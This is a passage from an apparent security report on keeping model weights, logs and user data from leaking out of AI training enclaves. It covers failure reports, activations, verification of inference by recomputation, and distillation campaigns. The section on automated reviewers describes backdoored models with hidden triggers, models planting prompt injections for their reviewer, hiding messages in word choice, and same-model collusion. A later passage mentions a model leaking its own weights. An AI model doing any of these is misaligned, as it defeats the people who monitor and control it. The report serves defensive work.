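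The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) found no evidence that this had happened and concluded that Microsoft did not know how the hackers had obtained the key. In a March 2024 correction, Microsoft admitted that it had never found a dump containing the key, although it still thought the key had probably left through an operational error and reached a debugging environment. The case doesn't prove that a redacted dump leaked anything, but Microsoft now forbids staff to take such dumps out of its production environment and concedes that credential scanners have limits.

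A fixed-format report is much safer. For each failure, the enclave could send one of 256 error codes, the number of one of 16,384 chips, one of eight stages of training, a step number up to about a million, and 20 counters that each fall into one of 16 ranges. The most it can carry is:

8 + 14 + 3 + 20 + (20 × 4) = 125 bits

At Meta's failure rate, malicious software that controlled every report could send about 1,080 bits a day. That is enough to send four encryption keys in a day, but sending 100 gigabytes of weights would take about two million years.

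These reports would identify most failures but not their causes. In three months of records from ByteDance, about 87 percent of failures, excluding deliberate restarts by staff, came with a clear sign such as an error message or exit code. But the same sign can have several causes, so an engineer with only the error code would have to guess. Wan and colleagues traced 62 "illegal memory access" errors in large jobs and found that 21 came from the infrastructure and 41 from users' code. Of four "not a number" failures, three came from the infrastructure and one from code.

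The 20 counters should include the model's error and the size of its training updates. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) found that both can spike briefly when a chip occasionally computes a wrong result without reporting a fault. Altenbernd and Wiesner also built a detector for harmful updates and found that repeating the latest training step could effectively limit the damage. An enclave could do this automatically without sending anything out.

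A guard could also reduce log messages to counts. Jiang and colleagues used software that splits each message into a fixed template and the details that vary. A guard could pass the template's number and drop the details, where a password or a user's text would appear. A sequence of a million messages drawn from 4,096 templates could still carry 12 million bits. If the guard sent only how often each template appeared, rounded to zero or a power of ten, the limit would fall to about 12,000 bits. But engineers would lose the details, which often contain the reason for an error.

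### Bringing the analysis inside

The alternative is to leave the logs where they are and send in software to read them. Jiang and colleagues built a suitable tool. It discards messages that also appear in the logs of successful runs with similar settings, then compares the remaining messages across machines and training steps to find outliers. It outputs a short list of suspicious messages, machines, stages and steps, which is close to the fixed-format report. The faulty machine was among the top five machines it flagged 80 percent of the time.

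A developer could test and sign such a tool once and run it after every failure. A failure that the tool doesn't recognize would need new code, and testing and signing that code could easily take longer than the diagnosis. The tool also has to keep more than the lines marked as errors. Filtering on that mark is the simplest way to shrink a log, but in a sample of 100 failures, only 54.8 percent of the useful lines had it.

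Engineers can also enter the enclave themselves. The draft standard from Thiergart and colleagues requires two authorized people to be present at all times wherever staff handle protected information. Anyone without the highest level of vetting needs a constant escort, who logs everything the visitor does, and nobody may bring in a wireless device or camera. If two custodians accompanied one engineer for an average diagnosis of 34.7 hours, the three would spend about 104 hours in total.

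| Method | Main cost | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Raw dump | Carrying hundreds of gigabytes on a drive | Loss of weights, keys and user data |
| Redacted dump | Listing every secret part of every type of dump | Anything missing from the list |
| Fixed-format report | The cause often stays unknown | Up to 125 hidden bits per failure |
| Signed analysis code | Testing each tool, with delays for new kinds of failure | A tool that leaks through its report |
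| Engineers inside | About 104 staff hours per diagnosis | Engineers remember research methods |

The developer should start with the fixed-format report and run the signed tools if the report doesn't settle the matter. It can then reserve visits for failures that nobody has seen before. A visiting engineer can't memorize the weights but can easily memorize a training method, so visits protect the weights much better than they protect the insights. The raw dump should always stay inside the enclave.

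### Numbers that nobody can read

Researchers who study how a model works often want its activations, the values it computes internally as it processes text. To a reviewer, a file of activations appears as columns of small positive and negative numbers. It looks much the same as a file of weights, or a file of activations with other data hidden in it.

A model's activations can also reveal a user's words. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different texts almost always produce different activations in a transformer. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two texts with the same activations. They also wrote a program that recovers the exact text from the activations.

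Recovery is practical because the model processes text from left to right, so the values at each position depend only on the text up to that point, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes. Someone who has the model can try every possible first token until the values match, then do the same for the second, and so on. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, recovering a 1,000-token text this way takes at most 100 million tries, while guessing the whole text at once would be infeasible.

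The proof treats the values as exact, while real computers round them, and a recipient without the weights can't test guesses in this way. These limits are only partly reassuring. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the proof to a model's output probabilities, the numbers it assigns to each possible next token, and notes that researchers have often trained a program to recover the input from them. The safest rule is to give activations and output probabilities the same security label as the text that produced them.

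Hidden data is a bigger problem. In the earlier example of a model with 100 layers, the activations for a 1,000-token text came to a billion numbers, or 2 gigabytes. If malicious software replaced the last bit of each number, most values would change by less than 1 percent, and the file could carry 125 megabytes of stolen data. About 800 such files could carry 100 gigabytes of weights. A reviewer who spent one second on each number would need almost 200 years for one file and would still find nothing wrong. The guard could set the last bit of every number to zero, but the software could then use the next bit, and the researchers would lose precision with each bit the guard cleared.

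Exporting the answer to a question is far better than exporting the data behind it. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations can be used to detect when it is lying. Signed code inside the enclave could test this on 1,000 texts and export the number of correct predictions. That number carries about 10 bits, while the activations would take up 2 terabytes.

This arrangement hinders research because scientists often find things by browsing data without a fixed question, and the draft standard forbids interactive programming inside a weight enclave. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether their stricter checks on code will work for interpretability research at all.

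Some findings have to be released as written summaries. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a data team that wants to know how a secret training recipe performs with different mixtures of data. Someone who knows the recipe summarizes the effect of each mixture without revealing the technique. At their second-highest level of protection, two people approve the summary and the system puts a unique mark in each recipient's copy so that investigators can trace a leak. If a guard rebuilds files, it would erase the mark, so the guard should add the mark after rebuilding. A summary like this is short enough for people to review properly.

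### Automated reviewers

Only an AI model could review a full gigabyte of logs, but people would still have to check what it flags. A model that wrongly flagged 27 percent of harmless text, as one did in the earlier test on White House documents, would create enough work for about 500 reviewers per gigabyte. At 0.1 percent, two reviewers would be enough. Automated log review is therefore practical only if false alarms are extremely rare, and tuning a model to reduce them usually makes it miss more secrets.

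The developer also has to check the automated reviewer, which it can do by planting fake secrets in the logs and having people reread a random sample of what the model passed. Neither test will reliably expose a reviewer that someone has tampered with. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment with models that had hidden instructions to insert security flaws into code when the year changed from 2023 to 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. A reviewing model with a similar trigger could catch every planted secret and still pass a file containing the trigger phrase. Adding a second model from a different developer would help, because an attacker would have to corrupt both.

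Agent transcripts are harder still, because the model under review may have written most of the text. It could plant instructions for the reviewer, a trick known as prompt injection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a 2025 demonstration in which prompt injection made GitHub's coding assistant leak keys and source code from private repositories. The model could also hide a message in its choice of words, which no reviewer can rule out. If the reviewer is a copy of the same model, the two may share a way of phrasing things that only they recognize, so the developer shouldn't let a model review its own transcripts.

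The reviewer's own output also needs limits. The reviewer reads everything, including material that no single employee may see, so an explanation such as "blocked because line 40 describes the new training method" could give away a secret. The reviewer should report only "pass" or "hold" to the low side and send any explanation to a cleared person inside.

Thiergart and colleagues, discussing imports, concede that the best available detectors of malicious content are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. An export filter that processes hostile text has the same weakness. They also want developers to record which version of a detector screened each item, so that a better version can screen it again later. For exports, a second screening can show the developer which secrets to treat as lost, though it can't recover them.

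### The cost of withholding logs

Because logs can leak information in so many ways, a developer might decide to release none. Safety researchers would then have to rely on the developer's own description of its models. If the developer reports only that an agent took three suspicious actions in a week, outsiders can't judge whether those actions were really suspicious, or whether the count missed many more, without seeing the agent's exact words and commands.

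Missing records can also leave an incident unexplained. Nine months after learning of the intrusion, Microsoft was still investigating 46 hypotheses about how the hackers had obtained its key. It had no logs showing the theft because it had not kept them long enough. The CSRB could not determine whether the hackers had taken other keys as well. The State Department, one of the victims, noticed the intrusion first and told Microsoft, which is a good argument for letting people outside a company see evidence.

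The enclave can keep all the logs it doesn't release. The transcripts of 1,000 agents, at 6 gigabytes a day in total, come to about 2.2 terabytes a year, which fits on a single drive. The guard can compute and publish a hash of each day's logs, which takes only 256 bits and reveals nothing useful about their contents. If investigators later gain access to the logs, they can recompute the hash to confirm that nobody has changed them since that day. They can't use the hash to check whether the logs were complete or accurate when the enclave first wrote them.

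Investigators should then work inside, under the same rules as the visiting engineers. Their analysis code needs a signature before it can run. If only the developer can sign it, the developer can reject a tool that might reveal something embarrassing, so an independent security reviewer should be able to approve the code instead.

When the investigators finish, they can choose the passages that support their findings. Ten excerpts of 3,000 words each would take one reviewer about two hours to read, so two people could check them properly before release. The developer may redact a passage if it gives a reason, but it shouldn't choose the excerpts, because it could pick ten in which the model behaved well.

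## Model outputs at scale and checking by recomputation

Logs can stay in the enclave until an investigator needs them, but a customer who asks a question expects an answer within seconds. Answers are also free text, which format rules barely restrict, and there are far too many to read. The service in the earlier example sends 100 million answers of 300 words a day. At 90,000 words per reviewer, reading them all would take about 333,000 people:

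100,000,000 × 300 ÷ 90,000 ≈ 333,000

A limit on outgoing data doesn't help much either. Those answers total 180 gigabytes a day, so a connection fast enough to carry them could also carry the example model's effective 100 gigabytes of weights in about 13 hours.

A developer can still check the narrower question of whether the approved model produced each answer. An attacker who controls the server running the model could replace some words with others that fit equally well, and send out the weights by encoding them in those word choices (a form of steganography). A person reading the answers would not notice. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Prevent Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) propose running the model again on a separate, trusted server and comparing the results.

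### Drawing words from a seed

A language model generates one token at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software then draws one at random. The random numbers come from a formula that always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, called the seed. If the server records its seed, another machine can repeat every draw.

One common method adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. Suppose a customer asks about the weather, and the model has written "The cloud should" so far:

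| Next word | Probability | Logarithm | Number from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear | 61% | –0.49 | 0.19 | –0.30 |
| lift | 30% | –1.20 | 0.89 | –0.31 |
| vanish | 1% | –4.61 | 0.11 | –4.50 |

The server should write "clear", but "clear" scores only 0.01 higher than "lift", and scores from two machines that haven't been tampered with may differ by that much. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. A machine that keeps three digits gets 100 for 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 if it adds from left to right, and 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. The order on a graphics chip often depends on how many requests the chip is handling at once. A second machine might therefore pick "lift", but no plausible rounding error would make it pick "vanish".

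Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's 4o-mini the same prompt with the same seed 1,000 times to measure how often its outputs varied. At about 95 percent of the points the answers reached, the next token was always the same. At about 5 percent there were two different next tokens, and at 0.2 percent there were more than two. When they ran a small Llama model on their own machines, the next token was always the same at 99.8 percent of the points, so much of the variation probably comes from the way a busy service runs a model.

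### Rerunning an answer

The proposed check works as follows:

1. The gateway between the model and its customers logs every question and answer, together with the seed and the versions of the model and code.
2. An isolated verification server picks logged answers at random.
3. It feeds the question and the answer into a trusted copy of the model, which computes the probabilities at every position in one pass.
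4. It repeats each draw with the recorded seed and scores the server's token by how likely honest rounding differences were to produce it.
5. It flags tokens with very low scores, and the security team investigates.

In step 3 the verification server predicts each word from the words the customer received before it, so a difference at one position doesn't carry over to later ones. If the server instead wrote its own answer and chose "lift" where the first server wrote "clear", the rest of the two answers could differ for innocent reasons. Using the existing text also takes less server time, because a model can typically process existing text three to ten times as fast as it can write new text.

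Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, give a compact formula for the score:

score = ln Φ(–Δ ÷ (σ√2))

Here Δ is the gap between the winning total and the total of the token the server sent, σ is the assumed size of the rounding noise, and Φ is the normal distribution's cumulative probability. With σ = 1, "clear" scores –0.69, which is the highest possible score, while "lift" scores –0.70 and "vanish" scores –6.5. A threshold of –5 would pass "clear" and "lift" but catch "vanish".

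The score alone had a flaw. On the largest model that Rinberg and colleagues tested, it rated roughly 0.1 percent of honest tokens as suspicious as a token can be. They therefore added a second test, based on how highly the model itself ranks the token before any random numbers come in:

| Class | Score | Model's own ranking | Most a token can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Above the threshold | Any | Depends on how many tokens are safe there |
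| Suspicious | Below it | Top 8 | 3 bits |
| Dangerous | Below it | Lower | About 16 bits |

### How much can still leak

The check limits how much can leak, even if no one knows the attacker's code. If the verification server would accept any of |A| tokens at some position, the choice among them carries at most log₂ |A| bits, by the same reasoning as for a field in a truck report. The limit is zero bits if the server would accept only "clear", and one bit if it would accept "clear" or "lift". Adding the limits for all positions gives the limit for the whole answer.

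Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models, two Llama and two Qwen, with 3 to 30 billion parameters. They used 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the ceiling on hidden data was below 0.5 percent of what the tokens could carry unchecked. An unchecked token can carry about 16 bits, so the ceiling was below about 0.08 bits per token, or one hidden bit per 12 or so tokens. Prompts of up to 12,000 tokens made the results slightly worse.

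In the main example, a service sends 1,000 gigabytes a day and the model's weights take up a terabyte. An attacker could get the weights out in about a day if outputs were not checked by recomputation. The check would limit the attacker to hiding at most 5 gigabytes a day, so the theft would take more than 200 days.

The slowdown of 200 times probably overstates the check's benefit, because it is measured against a server that can send any tokens at all. Such a server would produce gibberish, and customers would complain. In the paper's illustration, a server whose text still reads naturally hides about one bit per token. Compared with that, a ceiling of 0.08 bits per token is a slowdown of only about 12 times.

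A thief could also compress the weights before sending them out. Brown and Mazeika, in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, estimate that this could make them up to 16 times smaller with little loss. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) return to the threat in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. At 5 gigabytes a day, a terabyte of weights compressed 16 times would take 12 or 13 days to leave, which is still long enough for a security team to act if it notices the theft.

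Kezins (2026) retested the method in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* and found a 146-fold slowdown on a 30-billion-parameter model with ordinary prompts. In the worst case, the slowdown was 60- to 118-fold across six models.

However, the ceiling assumes an exceptionally well-informed attacker, with an outside accomplice who knows the seed and the model's probabilities. Rinberg and colleagues expect real leaks to be much smaller. They also prove a tighter limit for an accomplice who doesn't have the seed. If 2 percent of tokens could each take either of two values, as their experiments roughly suggest, that limit is just over 0.02 bits per token.

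A developer can combine the check with a tighter limit on outgoing data. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, propose compressing the answers before they leave, so that the same number fits under a lower limit.

### False alarms

Rinberg and colleagues give two different values for their false-positive rate, the share of honest tokens that the check wrongly classes as dangerous. The abstract gives a rate below 10⁻², which is one token in 100, while the list of contributions gives 10⁻² percent, which is one in 10,000. The second is almost certainly right, because the paper's charts plot the rate in percent.

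The difference decides whether the method is usable. A 300-word answer has about 400 tokens, so the chance that an honest one contains at least one false flag is:

1 – (1 – 0.0001)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 4%

If one token in 100 were dangerous, 98 percent of answers would contain at least one. Later data also fit the lower rate. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues applied the rule to a Llama model, and their results imply that only about 4 of 250 honest answers contained a dangerous token. At the higher rate, almost nine in ten would have contained one.

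Even 4 percent is 4 million answers a day for the example service, so a single dangerous token can't be grounds for an alarm. Rinberg and colleagues deliberately left open how to combine evidence from many tokens. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the crudest policy, which raises an alarm at the first dangerous token. The alarm went off in at least 98 percent of honest streams of 250 answers, and it never caught a compromised server that didn't know the seed.

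Their own monitor accumulates evidence from one answer to the next. It looks for a warning sign, which is a token that differs from the recomputed one at a position where the right token won by a wide margin. Suppose honest answers show the sign 10 percent of the time. The monitor starts with a value of 1, multiplies it by 2.8 after an answer with the sign, and multiplies it by 0.8 after an answer without it. On honest traffic the average multiplier is 1:

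0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1

The value then has no tendency to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitor runs. If a compromised server shows the sign in half its answers, the value will typically reach 200 after about 13 of them. (The real monitor averages seven versions of the sign and adjusts the multipliers as it goes. Allowing for errors in measuring the honest rate, its total chance of a false alarm is at most 1 percent.)

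On four models, this monitor caught every server that didn't know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. Servers that knew the seed were much harder to catch. On one Qwen model, the monitor detected a leak of 0.026 bits per token after a median of 85 answers. On another, where honest machines disagree more often, it had not detected a leak of 0.030 bits per token after all 250 answers.

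At that rate, even if all 100 million daily answers carried hidden data, 100 gigabytes of weights would take nearly two years to leave. But the 250 answers that the monitor missed could have carried about 2,100 bits, enough for eight encryption keys. Like a limit on volume, recomputation therefore protects the weights much better than it protects small secrets.

### What the developer has to trust

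Rinberg and colleagues list five assumptions behind the check:

1. The verification server runs its code correctly. It doesn't serve customers, so it can be slow, simple and isolated.
2. Every question and answer goes into a log that nobody can alter. An answer that bypasses the log also bypasses the check.
3. No attacker can predict or influence which answers the verification server will pick.
4. The verification server can't become a new way out for the weights. The developer can limit its output to a verdict.
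5. No attacker can influence the seeds. Otherwise the choice of seed could itself carry data, and the recomputed answer would match perfectly.

The paper is inconsistent on the last point, since its main text allows outside users to choose their own seeds. A developer should follow the stricter version. The monitor from Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues needs a sixth assumption, that the developer measured the honest rate while the server was honest. The developer must also measure that rate again whenever the model, hardware or typical questions change.

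The check doesn't cover signals hidden in the timing of answers or the theft of a backup drive. The experiments didn't include speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a service by having a small model draft tokens for the large one to accept or reject. Rinberg and colleagues think they can extend the method to it, though some versions would leave more room for hidden data.

Random checks require few samples if the attacker has to alter many answers. If 1 percent of answers carry hidden data, 460 random picks have a 99 percent chance of including at least one altered answer, whether the service sends a million answers or a billion. In practice, the verification server needs more samples because an altered answer's tokens may not look wrong. The companion paper *DiFR* (2025) reports that the token scores reliably reveal a wrongly configured model from batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens,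 but that the result applies to the whole batch.

A check that runs after an answer has been sent can't recall it. Rinberg and colleagues mention holding each answer until it passes and generating a new one if it fails. This would require recomputing every answer, and customers would have to wait.

Such a system also exposes bugs, so developers have reason to install it even if they don't expect a theft. In *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, Petrie and Mühlhäuser apply the idea to agreements between parties that distrust each other's hardware. They describe a device that records all traffic leaving a computing cluster. An inspector then picks outputs at random, and the cluster's owner has to show that a permitted computation predicts them well.

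### Honest answers that do harm

A perfect match shows only that the approved model produced the answer. If a customer gets the model to explain how to make a nerve agent, or the model describes a secret training method, the trusted copy will compute the same text and every token will pass. The developer therefore still needs filters that examine content, such as the nuclear classifier that Anthropic built with NNSA.

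Recomputation also can't catch a model that leaks its weights on its own initiative. Rinberg and colleagues exclude this case because the trusted copy has the same weights and would behave the same way. The method protects against a server that tampers with the outputs of a trustworthy model. A developer that distrusts the model has to treat all the information its answers could carry as a possible leak, and that is far more than 0.08 bits per token.

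Recomputation also does not show what a customer can learn by combining many answers, which is the mosaic effect applied to model outputs. Each answer may be genuine and harmless, but a rival can still train a copy of the model on a few million of them.

### Distillation campaigns

Developers commonly use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. It becomes a form of theft when a rival collects a model's answers in violation of the developer's terms.

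The US government says the large distillation campaigns had begun by late 2024. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the advisory, these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

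Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000, according to *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

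Anthropic told two US senators that people linked to Alibaba had later run a larger campaign, using about 25,000 fake accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, 2026. The Taiwanese outlet 台灣產經新聞網 reported this in *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes an operation that began in July and targeted the model's protected reasoning, the working that OpenAI withholds from the final answer. That reasoning could help a rival reproduce the model's abilities, which is a good reason to withhold it.

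These figures come from the companies that lost the data and from their government, and outsiders can't check the attributions, but the scale is plausible. For a service that sends 100 million answers a day, 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days would be about 0.6 percent of its traffic, too little to trigger a limit on total volume.

### Limits on accounts

The usual countermeasure is to limit what each customer can collect. Rinberg and colleagues recommend capping the number of questions per user, withholding the model's token probabilities and verifying the identity of high-volume customers. In effect, the developer keeps a release ledger for each customer, counting answers instead of facts.

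A cap on each account achieves little if one customer has thousands of accounts. In the Alibaba case, the average was modest:

28,800,000 ÷ 25,000 ÷ 45 ≈ 26 exchanges per account per day

Linking accounts that belong to the same customer matters much more than the exact cap on daily exchanges. The accounts averaged about 26 exchanges a day each, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. If the use was evenly spread, a cap of 20 a day would have stopped less than a quarter of it and annoyed many honest customers. If Anthropic had recognized all 25,000 accounts as one customer from the start and allowed that customer 1,000 exchanges a day, the total would have been 45,000, or 1/640 of the actual number.

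Developers therefore look for accounts that behave alike. C# Corner's *Anthropic Sounds Alarm on “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation Attacks Threatening Model Security* lists Anthropic's measures in February as detection systems, behavioral fingerprinting, stricter verification for educational and research access, and sharing warning signs with other laboratories. Sharing matters because, according to NSA, CISA and FBI, the campaigns spread their requests over several providers, so no single developer sees the whole pattern. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cooperate on this through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

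Monitoring of this kind can intrude on honest customers' privacy. Rinberg and colleagues suggest counting suspicious tokens under pseudonyms that change regularly, and reviewing more closely only when a count passes a set limit. The same approach could work for counting answers, but a pseudonym that changes too often would hide a slow campaign.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that, by October 2026, new methods had cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. What remains may still be useful to a rival. A 99 percent cut to a campaign of 28.8 million exchanges would leave 288,000, nearly twice the number that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. Nobody has published a number of answers below which distillation stops being worthwhile, so a developer has no obvious place to set the cap.

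Verifying customers' identities is also not enough, because a customer with a genuine identity can still collect answers. According to 台灣產經新聞網, the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that OpenAI and Google had confirmed supplying advanced AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Those sales were legal under American export rules.
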